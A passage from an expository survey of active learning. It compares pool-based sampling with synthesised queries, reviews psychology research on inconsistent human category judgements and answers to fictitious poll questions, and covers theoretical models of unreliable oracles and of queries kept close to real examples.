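In six of the ten categories, 999 well-chosen labels produced a better classifier than all 319,463. More labels should not make a classifier worse, so part of the advantage over large random samples is an artefact. Lewis and Gale suspected their own software, which picked out too many words as clues when it had a lot of data. They first reported that random sampling in some cases needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same score; Lewis published a corrigendum with additional data in SIGIR Forum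 in 1995. In a more ordinary example, Settles trained a classifier to tell messages about baseball from messages about hockey, with the two classes equally common. After 30 labels, uncertainty sampling reached 81% accuracy and random sampling 73%.

Examples chosen by one classifier can also be used to train another. In *Heterogeneous Uncertainty Sampling for Supervised Learning*, Lewis and Catlett used the same newswire titles to train a program that produces decision rules. That program was too slow to search the collection itself, so a fast probabilistic classifier picked the titles. After Lewis and Catlett corrected for the unnaturally high share of category members among the chosen titles, rules learned from 999 of them made significantly fewer errors than rules learned from 10,000 random titles.

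### What the 1992 failure had to do with it

The motives behind these papers are easiest to compare side by side.

| Work | Method | Reason for using real instances | The 1992 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and colleagues, 1989 | Selective sampling | Labels cost far more than instances | Still three years away |
| Seung and colleagues, 1992 | Query by committee | None; constructed questions might be quicker to find | No mention |
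| Freund and colleagues, 1992 | Query by committee | Constructed questions ignore the input distribution | No mention |
| Cohn and colleagues, 1994 | Selective sampling | Cost of labels, unknown input distribution | No mention |
| Lewis and Gale, 1994 | Pool-based sampling | A person probably couldn't interpret invented text | No mention |
| Lewis and Catlett, 1994 | Pool-based sampling | Invented cases can be nonsensical | No mention |
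| Freund and colleagues, 1997 | Query by committee | Input distribution, and unrecognisable images | A problem that filtering "may avoid" |

Settles's account therefore fits none of the first four papers. Cohn and colleagues do cite Baum and Lang, but for their earlier work on using queries to save computing time. The clearest evidence comes from the two papers by Freund and colleagues, which present the same algorithm five years apart. The 1992 paper gives the distribution as the only reason for filtering. The 1997 paper adds the unrecognisable digits as a second reason, with a cautious "may". The experiment later supplied a memorable argument for research on real instances, but it did not prompt that research.

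The history of pool-based sampling is closer to the usual story. Lewis and Gale did worry about what a human teacher could understand, though they cited no experiment and seem to have got the idea from thinking about text. Lewis and Catlett represented a title as 67,331 yes-or-no answers, one for each word that occurred anywhere in the collection, and the average title contained about nine of those words. A program free to choose the answers would have shown its labeller many unrelated words. They also gave a medical example, a made-up question about whether a pregnant, non-smoking man has a high risk of heart disease. Each attribute makes sense and only the combination is absurd, unlike the grey tangles that come from averaging two digits.

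None of these early tests put the selected questions to a person. Equations supplied the labels for the power system, and simulated networks supplied them for query by committee. Lewis and Gale took theirs from the newswire's keywords. Lewis and Catlett explain that it was impractical to have experts label a hundred thousand titles for an experiment. But a looked-up label can differ from the answer a person would give. The category "bonds" took in any story with the word "bond" in its keyword, including the obituary of an ornithologist named James Bond, which a human labeller would surely have excluded. The belief that people cope better with real instances was plausible from the start, but these experiments could not confirm it.

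### The price of staying with real data

Wang and Dughmi show how much a program can lose by giving up invented questions. To learn a straight boundary between points in a plane, a program that chooses from a pool needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε, which in the worst case is no better than random sampling. They take this result from Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang's 2015 work. A program that can ask about any point in the plane needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels.

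Wang and Dughmi start with 1,000 points in a row, exactly one of which is positive, and the program may need 999 questions to find it. This problem would not normally arise with a straight boundary, which cannot separate a single point from the middle of a row. They therefore bend the row into a convex curve, such as the circle in Dasgupta's example. Each point then sticks out slightly beyond the straight line joining its neighbours, so a straight boundary can separate any one point from the other 999.

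Suppose the program can now ask about points on a second circle, with the same centre but 100 times as wide. The boundary cuts off only a sliver of the small circle, but relative to the large circle it passes very close to the centre, so nearly half of the large circle is positive. Four questions about points spaced a quarter of the way round from each other will find both a positive and a negative point. Halving the arc between two neighbours with different labels ten times then locates one end of the positive arc to within a tenth of a degree. This gives the direction of the boundary from the centre and leaves one or two candidates among the original points, which the program can check directly. It needs about 15 questions instead of up to 999.

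Wang and Dughmi's proof for boundaries in general uses triangles. If three invented points have the same label, every real point inside the triangle they form must have it too, because a straight line cannot separate a point inside a triangle from all three corners. With at most seven questions placed around the middle of the data, the program can label at least a twelfth of the remaining points. For 1,000 points, this guarantees that about 560 questions are enough, a modest improvement on 999. For a million points, about 1,110 are enough, while asking only about points in the pool may take almost a million.

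The theorem describes the worst case, and real data are often easier. When the boundary and the instances come from suitably even distributions, query by committee achieves the exponential saving without inventing any examples. The circle is also extreme because a program that always answers "negative" will be wrong about only one point in 1,000, so the large number of questions is a serious problem only if that point matters. Such rare cases did matter to Lewis and Gale, whose rarest category made up 0.07% of the titles. They avoided a long search by giving the program three members of the category at the start, and they observed that without such help it might sample more or less at random until it found one.

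Real images of digits occupy a thin, curved part of the space of all images, somewhat as the 1,000 points occupy a circle in the plane. In the geometric example, the whole saving comes from questions about points off the circle. With digits, the equivalent questions show people images that nobody would write, and Lang and Baum's method ran into trouble with such images. Wang and Dughmi assume an oracle that labels every point correctly, and they leave errors in the labels to future work. Their result therefore gives the value of invented questions when the labeller can answer all of them. If the answers become unreliable away from real data, some or all of that value disappears.

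### Real examples that are still poor questions

A pool of real examples excludes impossible cases such as pregnant men, but it can still include borderline ones. Lewis and Catlett noticed that their classifier might give a title a probability of 0.5 because an expert would put such titles in the category half the time, and more training could not change that. They saw some evidence that the program was choosing these "murky" titles towards the end of its runs, as one would expect once its boundary had closed in on the region where people hesitate. Uncertainty sampling cannot distinguish a classifier's lack of training from real ambiguity in a title, since both produce a score near 0.5.

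Other real examples waste questions even though people can answer them. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) studied visual question answering, in which a program answers questions about pictures. They tried eight active learning methods with five models on four datasets, and a wide range of these methods failed to beat random selection. They traced this failure to groups of examples that the methods tended to choose but the models could not learn. Some of the questions required the model to read text in the picture, and others required knowledge that the picture did not contain. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed such examples from the pool, active learning needed fewer labels to reach the same accuracy.

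A person can usually read a sign in a photograph, so many of these examples would have been easy to label. But the program could not use the labels, so it remained uncertain and kept selecting similar examples. In the 1992 failure, by contrast, the difficulty lay at least partly with the labeller. This case shows that drawing questions from real data does not guarantee that the answers will be worth paying for.

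Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, proposed a way to keep the program from choosing isolated oddities. Their method multiplies an instance's uncertainty score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool, raised to a power that sets how much similarity counts. With a power of 1, a strange instance with an uncertainty of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.1 scores 0.09. A more typical one with an uncertainty of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.3, so the program selects it for labelling first. The rationale is that a label is more useful if the program can learn from it about many other instances.

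Weighting by density helps against implausible questions, but it would probably help less with the groups that Karamcheti and colleagues found, because the members of a large group resemble one another and so raise each other's scores. It can also do harm, because it would lower the ranking of the ultrasound images with implants, whose labels are worth having. Borderline cases may not move at all. A hastily written digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is common in scanned post, so it has many close neighbours in the pool and stays high in the queue, even though the labeller cannot say which digit it is.

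## What labellers do with unanswerable questions, and models of them

A labeller who sees a digit that could be a 1 or a 7 may guess, or say she doesn't know if the program allows that answer. If she sees the same digit again, she may repeat her answer or change it. If she guesses afresh each time, the program can ask several times and take the majority answer, but asking again doesn't help if she always gives the same wrong answer. Psychologists and pollsters studied these habits well before computer scientists included them in theories of learning from queries.

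### Is a bookend furniture?

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first thing belonged to the second category. The same students answered again some weeks later. They agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about doubtful cases such as bookends, and often changed their answers to these between sessions.

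Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the pairs. For 324 of them, about two-thirds, between 5% and 95% of students said yes. Individuals tended to change their answers on the same pairs that divided the group. Psychologists drew up the lists, so the two-thirds figure doesn't estimate how often people meet doubtful cases in daily life. But bookends, olives and tomatoes are ordinary objects, so a program can produce a borderline case without inventing anything.

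However, people who disagree with each other may still each give the same answer when asked again. Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, asked 32 students yes-or-no questions about 132 items and repeated the questions two weeks later. When asked whether chess is a sport, the students were split almost evenly, with 58% of answers being no, yet 83% of them gave the same answer both times. If each student had answered at random both times, with a 58% chance of "no", only about 51% would have repeated their answer (0.58² + 0.42²). Most of the disagreement over chess was therefore between people with fairly settled views. A program that learned from one of these students would get mostly consistent answers, and it would learn that student's idea of a sport.

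Koriat and Sorka (2015), in *The construction of categorization judgments*, suggest that some answers change because people put them together from whatever considerations come to mind, and seldom look up a stored answer. When Koriat and Sorka asked nine people whether an egg is an animal, one consideration in favour was that eggs contain DNA, and one against was that eggs cannot breathe. In their model, a person draws up to seven considerations at random, stops early if three in a row favour the same answer, and chooses the answer that most of them favour.

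In a simplified version without the early stop, if 90% of the available considerations favour "yes", two answers from the same person will match 99% of the time. If only 55% do, the person says yes 61% of the time and two answers match just 52% of the time. The same process can therefore lead people to answer consistently about apples but almost at random about olives. The model also predicts that people will be faster and more confident when they give the majority answer, which is what Koriat and Sorka found. A program could therefore learn from a labeller's hesitation as well as her label.

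Koriat and Sorka assume that people with the same background draw on largely the same considerations. The chess answers fit that assumption badly, because if people who split almost evenly were drawing on the same considerations, individuals should have wavered when asked again. Some students may have been consistent because they remembered their first answers. But in another of Hampton and colleagues' experiments, those who reported trying to recall their earlier answers were not significantly more consistent than the rest.

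Hampton describes an experiment in which the psychologist Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object whose diameter was halfway between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Across questions of this type, 63% of people put the object in the category whose members vary more in size, such as pizza. But when Rips asked a separate group which category the object was more similar to, 69% chose the one with the fixed size. For anyone who knows that coins come in standard sizes, an object halfway in diameter is not halfway between the categories. A later study found the gap between the two judgements only when people thought aloud, so the effect is not robust, but it suggests that a small change in wording can reverse the answer to an in-between question.

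Hampton also asked about a creature whose parents were both zebras but which, because of a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of his participants said that it was really a zebra, even though the description is clear and the usual rule about parentage makes it one. A program that used this case to find out whether ancestry or appearance matters more would get an answer, but that answer might hold only for cases in which a diet transforms an animal.

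### Does a "maybe" option help?

Hampton and colleagues tested whether allowing people to say "maybe" makes their other answers more reliable, as it should if people know which cases are borderline. In their study, 32 students had to answer yes or no, while 30 others could choose "definitely yes", "maybe" or "definitely no" and were told to give a definite answer only when they were sure.

People are less likely to repeat an answer when they have three options instead of two, so Hampton and colleagues adjusted the second group's scoring to make the comparison fair. They counted how often people stayed on the same side of the line between "definitely yes" and everything else, did the same for "definitely no", and averaged the results. Consistency was 83.6% with the "maybe" option and 83.2% without it. Their explanation is that the option replaces one vague line with two, and that deciding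 whether an olive is definitely a fruit is no easier than deciding whether it is a fruit.

The result was different for general knowledge in a smaller experiment with 32 students and a gap of one week, where an "unsure" option raised the consistency of answers to factual questions from 82% to 90%. The students repeated 80% of their "unsure" answers about facts but only about half of those about categories. People can evidently tell when they lack a piece of information, but they are much worse at telling when a case is on the edge of a concept they know well. Labellers need this second skill when a program generates a figure between a 4 and a 7 for them to label.

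### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Labellers may also answer questions that have no content. George Bishop, a political scientist, asked Americans whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had made up, should be repealed. A third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a short account of the poll by his former employer.

*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reviews this research and adds a British study. The share of people who gave an opinion on the invented act fell from a third to around one in ten when interviewers first gave them an explicit chance to say they had none. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser got similar figures with two real acts so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of them. An older claim that 70% of the public had views on a "Metallic Metals Act" turned out to be apocryphal.

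People's passing remarks showed that they had guessed what the obscure acts were about and were judging their guesses. Their answers also correlated with their confidence in the government. Both findings are evidence against the theory that people without an opinion answer at random, which would let a pollster average out the noise. Sturgis and Smith asked people across Britain about a fictitious "Monetary Control Bill", with five answers ranging from strong support to strong opposition. A significant minority took a side. People who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to take a side, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest first, but people who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to.

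A labeller who replaces a meaningless question with a meaningful one of her own will give answers that look sensible and may well be consistent. If others make the same substitution, hiring more labellers won't expose the mistake. Questions about fictitious bills are only loosely comparable to meaningless images, though, because nobody mistakes a square of static for an ordinary digit. A fictitious bill sounds just like a real one, and people have some reason to trust an interviewer not to make up laws. The closer parallel is an invented case, described in words, that reads naturally but leaves out a fact the labeller would need.

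### Random gaps and lists of exceptions

In the 1990s theorists began to replace the perfect oracle with fallible ones. Dana Angluin and Donna Slonim studied an oracle with random gaps in its knowledge in 1994, and Frazier and colleagues published a model of a "consistently ignorant teacher" the same year. Avrim Blum and colleagues published *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries* in 1995, and Angluin and colleagues studied limited and malicious membership queries in 1997. The models differ in how the oracle can fail and on which queries.

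| Work | Model | What can go wrong | If the program repeats a question | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angluin and Slonim | Random omissions | "I don't know" | Same answer | Anywhere, by independent coin flips |
| Angluin and colleagues | Limited queries | "I don't know" | Same answer | On a list of instances chosen by an adversary |
| Angluin and colleagues | Malicious queries | A wrong answer | Same answer | On a list of instances chosen by an adversary |
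| Frazier and colleagues | Consistently ignorant teacher | "I don't know" | Same answer | Wherever the teacher's knowledge leaves the answer open |
| Blum and colleagues | Unreliable boundary queries | A wrong answer or "I don't know" | No guarantee that it helps | Within a fixed distance of the boundary |

Most of these models make the answers persistent because that is the harder case. If errors are independent each time a question is asked, the program can repeat the question and take the majority answer, a method that Yasubumi Sakakibara analysed in 1991. With a 20% chance of error per answer, the majority of five answers is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 1%. A program that can handle persistent answers can also handle changing ones, by recording the first answer to each question and never asking it again. People seem to fall between these extremes. The students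 who were asked twice about chess mostly stood by their answers, so asking them eleven times would have shown their settled view more clearly but not made it more correct.

Angluin and Slonim's learner has to find a concept made up of alternative conditions, as in Valiant's "A and B, or else C and D and E". The first time it asks about an instance, a coin flip decides whether the oracle answers correctly or says "I don't know", and the oracle repeats that response if asked again. The learner can also make equivalence queries, and any counterexamples it gets are reliable. Angluin and Slonim proved that the learner very probably finds the concept in polynomial time.

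When an oracle leaves random questions unanswered, a program can often get the same information from a related question. If the oracle fails on 30% of questions independently, the chance that it fails on ten related ones in a row is about six in a million. With people, the failures are unlikely to be independent. A person who can't classify one figure between a 5 and a 7 will probably have trouble with every similar figure, so asking about those instead is unlikely to help.

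Angluin and colleagues replaced the coin flips with an adversary that tries to make the program fail by choosing which instances the oracle cannot handle. For a limited query, the oracle answers "I don't know" on these instances and answers all others correctly. For a malicious query, it may answer wrongly on them without warning. The researchers measure the damage by L, the number of affected instances plus their total length, and allow the program more time as L grows.

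They had Lang and Baum's digits in mind. Their more lenient standard lets the program's final rule classify the "I don't know" instances in any way, on the reasoning that if no person can say whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter what the program calls it. They found polynomial-time algorithms for several kinds of concept, including Valiant's alternative conditions. These algorithms work with either type of query as long as the program also has reliable counterexamples.

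Angluin and colleagues' results give a theoretical reason to let labellers abstain. A program that can learn despite wrong answers can always learn despite omissions, because it can fill each gap with a guess. They left open whether the reverse holds for polynomial-time learning, but showed that, for one class of concepts, hidden errors require far more questions than open omissions. But this advantage depends on the definite answers being right, and Hampton and colleagues' students kept changing their definite answers about categories even when they could say "maybe".

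A more serious difficulty is that L counts the exceptions one by one. On the black-and-white grid of 16 by 16 squares, about 8.8 billion images differ from a single borderline figure in exactly five squares, and most of them would presumably puzzle a person just as much. Listing them would bring L to more than two trillion, so a limit on running time that grows with L guarantees almost nothing. The model is better suited to a few scattered errors, such as mistyped entries, than to the borderline figures that inspired it.

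### Ignorance that follows a pattern

Frazier and colleagues described a teacher's ignorance much more compactly. Their teacher may say "I don't know" only if her other answers leave the matter open. Suppose a doctor orders a test for patients whose temperature is above some threshold, and she is sure only that the threshold lies between 38 and 39 degrees. She says yes above 39, no below 38 and "I don't know" in between. If she had said yes at 38.5, she could not say "I don't know" at 38.7, because a higher temperature would also be above the threshold.

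Such a teacher behaves like a panel of rules that answers only when every rule gives the same answer. In this example, the rules are all the thresholds from 38 to 39. The region of uncertainty in selective sampling is built the same way, except that here the uncertainty is the teacher's and the program has to learn it. The program succeeds when it reproduces all three answers exactly. In the example, it can find both 38 and 39 with a halving search, and those two numbers determine every temperature at which she has no answer, however many there are. Angluin and colleagues acknowledge that this model can represent far more omissions than theirs.

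A model of what labellers don't know fits some labellers better than others. The students in Hampton and colleagues' study were consistent about which facts they did not know, so a program could reasonably try to map those gaps. When the questions were about categories, half of the "unsure" answers had changed after a week. The points where "yes" gives way to "I don't know" would then move from one session to the next, and a program that tried to reproduce them exactly would be fitting noise.

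### Errors near the boundary

Blum and colleagues model an oracle that is unreliable only near the decision boundary. It labels an instance correctly if the instance is farther than a fixed radius r from the boundary. If the instance is closer, the oracle may answer wrongly or say that it doesn't know. They also assume that the input distribution puts no real data within r of the boundary, so the trained program will never have to classify anything there.

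Their assumption is reasonable for the average of a 5 and a 7, which no one would write, but too optimistic for many other concepts. Real digits can be ambiguous, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's students disagreed about common household objects. If the band really is empty, however, wrong answers inside it may seem not to matter.

In one dimension, unanswerable questions don't stop the halving search from finishing in the band or at its edge. If the band contains no real data, a threshold anywhere in it classifies all the real data correctly.

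The same errors can be ruinous in two dimensions, as a short example (not one of Blum and colleagues' results) illustrates. Suppose the true boundary is a horizontal line at height 0, with positive instances above it, and r is 0.05. The program searches vertically for the boundary at horizontal positions 0 and 0.1. Wrong answers lead it to place the first crossing at height 0.05 and the second at −0.05. Both points are inside the empty band, but the line through them falls by 0.1 over a horizontal distance of 0.1, so it slopes at 45 degrees when it should be flat.

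The fitted line soon leaves the band as it moves away from those two points. At a horizontal position of 1, its height is −0.95, so the program will classify a real instance there with a height of −0.5 as positive, although the unreliable answers extend only a tenth of that distance from the true boundary. If the real data are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 2, centred on the origin, except for the band, which is empty, the program misclassifies about 24% of them.

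In general, if two points a distance d apart are misplaced by r in opposite directions, the line through them tilts by an angle whose tangent is 2r/d. With points 2 apart, the tilt in the example shrinks to about 3 degrees, the line stays inside the band all the way across the square, and the program makes no mistakes on real data. Baum's algorithm for hidden units instead moves only slightly from one boundary point to the next, because a long step might land on the plane of a different unit. These short steps magnify any error in the points.

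Wider spacing also helps less as the number of dimensions grows. With 256 pixels, the program has to measure the slope of the plane in 255 perpendicular directions. If it steps a distance of 2 in each direction, and the first point is off by 0.05 one way and all the others by 0.05 the other way, the slopes combine to a tilt of about 39 degrees. This is the worst case, and independent errors would partly cancel. Still, a program can learn a badly wrong rule for real handwriting from an oracle that is wrong only about images nobody will ever write.

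The important factor is therefore how an algorithm uses the answers. Blum and colleagues took their approach from Baum's algorithm for two hidden units, which starts from real examples and queries their reflections. This approach does not try to measure the boundary's position.

Suppose an instance is positive if both coordinates are above 0, so the two boundary lines pass through the origin. A negative example may fail one of these conditions or both, and its label does not show which. To find out, the program changes the sign of both coordinates and submits the result for labelling. (−3, −2) becomes (3, 2), which is positive, so the original failed both conditions. (−3, 2) becomes (3, −2), which is still negative, so the original failed only one.

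With the negatives sorted in this way, a straight line separates those that fail both conditions from the positives. Negatives that fail exactly one condition have coordinates with opposite signs, so the product of their coordinates is negative, while it is positive for every positive example. The program can learn this second rule by linear programming too if it treats products of inputs as additional inputs. It then accepts an instance only if the instance satisfies both rules.

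Most of these questions are about points well away from the boundary, where the oracle is reliable, but some are about points close to it. The real example (−3, 0.01) is 3 units from the nearest positive instance, but its reflection, (3, −0.01), is next to the boundary and may get a wrong answer. Blum and colleagues proved that a version of the method can tolerate such errors, and they extended it to pairs of planes that do not pass through the origin.

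The mathematics doesn't guarantee that a person's answers will be useful. The reflection of a black-and-white image is its photographic negative, so a program learning to tell 7s from 4s would show the labeller a white 4 on a black background. She would say that it is not a 7, and she would say the same for every 4. Her answers would be easy, consistent and correct, but they would not sort the examples, because her concept of a 7 is not the pair of planes through the origin that the mathematics assumes.

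### Labellers who abstain and labellers who learn

An "I don't know" can help to locate the boundary. In *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016), Songbai Yan, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Tara Javidi studied a labeller who may abstain as well as make mistakes. If she abstains more often the closer an instance is to the boundary, the program can compare her abstention rates at different points. Suppose she declines 10% of questions about 0.2 and 80% of questions about 0.3. The program can infer from her abstentions alone that the boundary is nearer to 0.3.

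This approach works only if abstentions are a sign of closeness to the boundary. Labellers may well abstain on borderline figures, but they would also decline to classify a square of static, so a program that invents its own images could misidentify a region of meaningless ones as the border between two digits. The approach also requires a labeller to respond afresh each time, because a rate can't be estimated if she just repeats her first response.

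Labellers may also stop abstaining as they gain experience. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) models a labeller helping to build a classifier for web pages about basketball. She has no trouble until she reaches a page that sells basketball jerseys. She skips it and a few more like it, then suddenly decides how to treat all pages about basketball clothing. Todd Kulesza and colleagues had observed this behaviour in 2014 when people sorted web pages by topic. For the topic of travel, people made separate decisions about photography, rental cars and medical tourism.

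In the model, the instances that the labeller cannot yet classify fall into one or more regions. Each new question about a region has a probability β of triggering an "epiphany", after which she labels everything in that region correctly. Only new instances count, so the program can't force a decision by asking about the same page repeatedly.

Huang and colleagues adapted selective sampling to this labeller. If she abstains, their program leaves the set of surviving rules unchanged and moves on. For one unknown region, they proved that the number of extra questions has two parts: the number it takes to learn the part of the problem she already understands, and at most (3/β) ln(4/δ) more, where δ is the permitted failure rate. If β is 0.05 and δ is 5%, the second part is at most about 263 questions, although the epiphany arrives after 20 on average. The program may not need to wait for the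 epiphany if the unknown region is small enough to ignore or if the surviving rules already agree about it. They tested the analysis in simulations.

Their labeller always reaches the correct decision, but it is not obvious what "correct" means for a page about jerseys. She seems to be extending her concept to cases she had never considered, and another person could reasonably extend it differently. That is fine if she is building a classifier for her own use. But if several people are labelling for a shared system, each may extend the concept in a different way, and the program will again receive answers that contradict each other even though each person is consistent.

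A program can also teach its labellers. Cha tried this in *Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) with 127 physicians, none of them radiologists. One group of 62 judged whether chest X-rays were normal, and the other 65 had to distinguish fluid in the lungs from pneumonia. In each of four rounds, a physician took a test on labelled images, studied seven X-rays for 12 seconds each, and then labelled 30 new ones, which Cha used to retrain a small neural network. About half of the physicians saw the correct labels with the seven study images, while the rest saw only the images.

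The physicians who saw the labels and those who didn't began at the same level. By the fourth round, those who had seen the labels were more accurate by 0.77 standard deviations on the first task and 1.01 on the second. The networks that learned from their answers were also better, by 0.55 and 1.02 standard deviations. When Cha replaced the physicians with neural networks, these artificial labellers improved with training, but the networks that learned from them gained little. Cha concludes that people generalise from a few examples in a way that the artificial labellers could not. Cha compared people with only one simple type of network, so the result can't show that the ability is uniquely human.

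The study is encouraging for a program that invents its questions, but the evidence is indirect. The 30 X-rays were real, and Cha's program picked them at random, so the physicians did not face a series of difficult images from near the boundary. They answered on a slider, which let them express doubt but not abstain. Above all, Cha had a correct label for every image the physicians studied, whereas a figure halfway between a 5 and a 7 has none, so training could at most get the labellers to follow the same convention.

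## Keeping invented examples close to real ones, from 2012

Cha trained the labellers. Other researchers have instead changed the questions, making each invented instance closely resemble a real one. They assume that a person who can classify the real instance can also classify the invented one.

### Small changes to real examples

In *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012) built a formal model on the assumption that people can label invented examples that are close to real ones. They were responding partly to the 1992 experiment. Their example is a program that learns to diagnose patients from their records. A record invented from scratch might look like gibberish to a doctor, but she could probably make sense of a real record with one or two entries changed.

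In the model, an instance is a string of n bits, such as the answers to n yes-or-no questions about a patient. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. A query is *q-local* if its Hamming distance from some training example is at most q. If q is 0, the program can learn only from the examples it receives, and if q is n, it can ask about any string. Awasthi and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, each increase of q by one makes the learner strictly more powerful.

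Even a single change to a real example can help a great deal. Imagine a wall with 20 switches, each of which either toggles a lamp whenever it is flipped or does nothing. The program can find out which switches work with 20 questions. It takes one observed setting of the wall and asks, for each switch, what the lamp would do if only that switch were flipped.

The method also copes with random errors. If 10% of labels are wrong, a comparison between two of them gives the wrong answer 18% of the time. But the program can test the same switch from 15 different observed settings and take the majority result, which is wrong only about 0.2% of the time. Learning this kind of rule, called a parity, from random examples that contain errors is notoriously difficult.

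Most of Awasthi and colleagues' results allow on the order of log n changes to a record with n entries, or about ten when n is 1,000. With several changes, a program can discover which entries matter in combination. To test whether fever and cough interact in a diagnosis, it takes a real record and requests labels for all four combinations of the two symptoms, leaving every other entry unchanged. A positive diagnosis counts as 1 and a negative one as 0. The program adds the labels for "both" and "neither" and subtracts the labels for "fever only" and "cough only". If the diagnosis requires both symptoms, the total is 1 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 1. If it depends on fever alone, the total is 1 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 0. The program repeats the test on other records, extends the combinations that matter by one entry at a time, and then fits a weight to each. A combination of ten entries requires 1,024 versions of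 a single record, which is impractical in a clinic even though the proof allows it.

Bary studied what a program can do with one change per question. Her algorithm learns Valiant's alternative conditions much as his own does. It flips each feature of a real positive example, restores it before flipping the next, and drops the features that made no difference to the label. Suppose the concept is "A and B, or else C and D", and the example has A and B but neither C nor D. Only flipping A or B changes the label, so the program recovers "A and B".

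The procedure goes wrong if flipping one feature breaks one condition but satisfies another. Suppose the concept is "A and B, or else C without A", and the example has all three features. Without A, the example is still positive because it meets the second condition, so the program drops A and ends up with the condition "B", which is too broad. Bary assumes that the data contain enough "evident" examples, for which this cannot happen, and her program deletes any condition that accepts a known negative example. She also proves that learning from evident examples without queries would be as hard as learning decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions. Theorists widely believe that learning decision trees is intractable.

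The table lists the main results. Bary proved the first and Awasthi and colleagues the others.

| What the program can learn | Changes per question | Assumption about the data | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative conditions | 1 | Evident examples of each condition are reasonably common | Polynomial |
| Weighted sums of a limited number of combinations, including shallow decision trees | Order of log n | Changing one entry never alters an instance's frequency by more than a fixed factor | Polynomial |
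| Larger decision trees | Order of log n | Entries are independent, and neither value is too rare | Polynomial |
| Alternative conditions | Order of log n | All instances are equally likely | Slightly more than polynomial |

All four results assume that some rule of the right type fits the concept. If none does and the program must find the best approximation, questions made by changing a fixed number of features in a real example may not help. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, when all instances are equally likely, a program can learn efficiently from random examples alone anything it can learn efficiently in this way. This limit matters for human labellers because their concepts seldom follow a simple rule exactly.

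The assumption in the second row, local smoothness, is meant to capture the idea that a small change to a natural instance leaves it natural. If the fixed factor is α, each value of each entry has to occur in at least 1/(1 + α) of all instances. Some real data are far from smooth. In Lewis and Catlett's newswire titles, the average word appeared in only about one title in 7,500, so α would have to be around 7,500 or more. α is an exponent in the algorithm's running time, so the guarantee is useless for such titles.

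Hamming distance is also a poor measure of what makes sense to a person. The pregnant man in Lewis and Catlett's medical example is one flipped entry away from a real patient. In images, one flipped entry changes too little. If a program flips any one pixel in a 16 by 16 image of a 7, a person would still call it a 7, so Bary's procedure would drop all 256 pixels and leave a condition that accepts any image. One-bit changes are better suited to data in which single entries carry meaning, and even there someone has to exclude the impossible combinations.

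Bary's own experiment used 8,439 real, unaltered tweets for which crowd workers had recorded the overall sentiment and marked the words that conveyed it. She argues that workers who mark a word are answering, in a broader way, whether changing it would affect the label. A classifier that used only the marked words outperformed one that used all the common words. When it was trained on a tenth of the tweets, 77% of those it called positive were positive, compared with 71% for the unrestricted classifier trained on the full set. People can evidently point out the features that matter to them, and asking them to do so may be cheaper than asking about thousands of altered tweets.

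### Asking about the nearest real example

Another approach lets the program compute the question it would ideally ask, but shows the labeller a similar real instance instead. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2015) proposed this in *Active learning via query synthesis and nearest neighbour search*. Schumann and Rehbein (2019) adapted the method and describe its steps in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*. The program averages its positive and negative examples separately, then runs a halving search between the two averages, showing the labeller the real instance closest to each midpoint. Once it is close to the boundary between the two classes, it moves along the boundary and asks about the real instances nearest to further points.

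In one dimension the substitution does no harm. Suppose the true threshold is 0.3 and the nearest real instances on either side are at 0.1 and 0.32. The program generates a query at 0.25, which is negative, but the labeller sees the nearest real instance, at 0.32, and answers "positive". The search ends at about 0.21, halfway between the two real instances. This is off by 0.09, but no real instance lies in the gap, so the program classifies all of them correctly. In a space with many dimensions, however, the nearest real instance may differ from the generated one in the very respect that the query was meant to test.

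Mayer and Timofte (2018) encountered this problem with images in *Adversarial Sampling for Active Learning*. Their program uses a generator, a neural network trained to produce images that resemble real ones, to make a picture that the classifier labels with very low confidence. It then selects the most similar real picture in the pool for a person to label. To speed up the search, the program compares pictures using 50 numbers for each. From almost ten million photographs of scenes, it selected a round of pictures to label in about 8 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for a program that scored every photograph.

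The method beat random selection in eight of ten tests. In telling 5s from 7s, it reached 98.5% accuracy with 200 labels, while random selection needed 500. One of its failures was in recognising whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. The generated picture might show a face with glasses, and the closest real picture would be a very similar face without them, because the 50 numbers described the whole face and the glasses were a small part of it.

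Mayer and Timofte fixed the glasses problem by comparing pictures on the features that the classifier was using. The method then did as well as scoring every picture, but it was no longer faster, because the program had to recompute the features in every round. The approach is also circular, because a neighbour is a good substitute only if it matches the ideal question in the features that determine the label, and the program is still learning those features.

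Tran, Do and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Generative Active Deep Learning*, reversed the order. A person labels a real image that the program selects as informative, and a network then produces a close variant, which is given the same label without anyone looking at the variant. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the variant will be about as informative as the original. They report that the method did better on four standard image collections than active learning or artificial variants alone.

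This spares people from interpreting invented images, but it adds a risk of wrong labels. Informative images tend to be near the program's boundary, which late in training is also close to the person's. That is where a small change is most likely to turn a 5 into something the person would call a 7.

### Editing sentences that people can read

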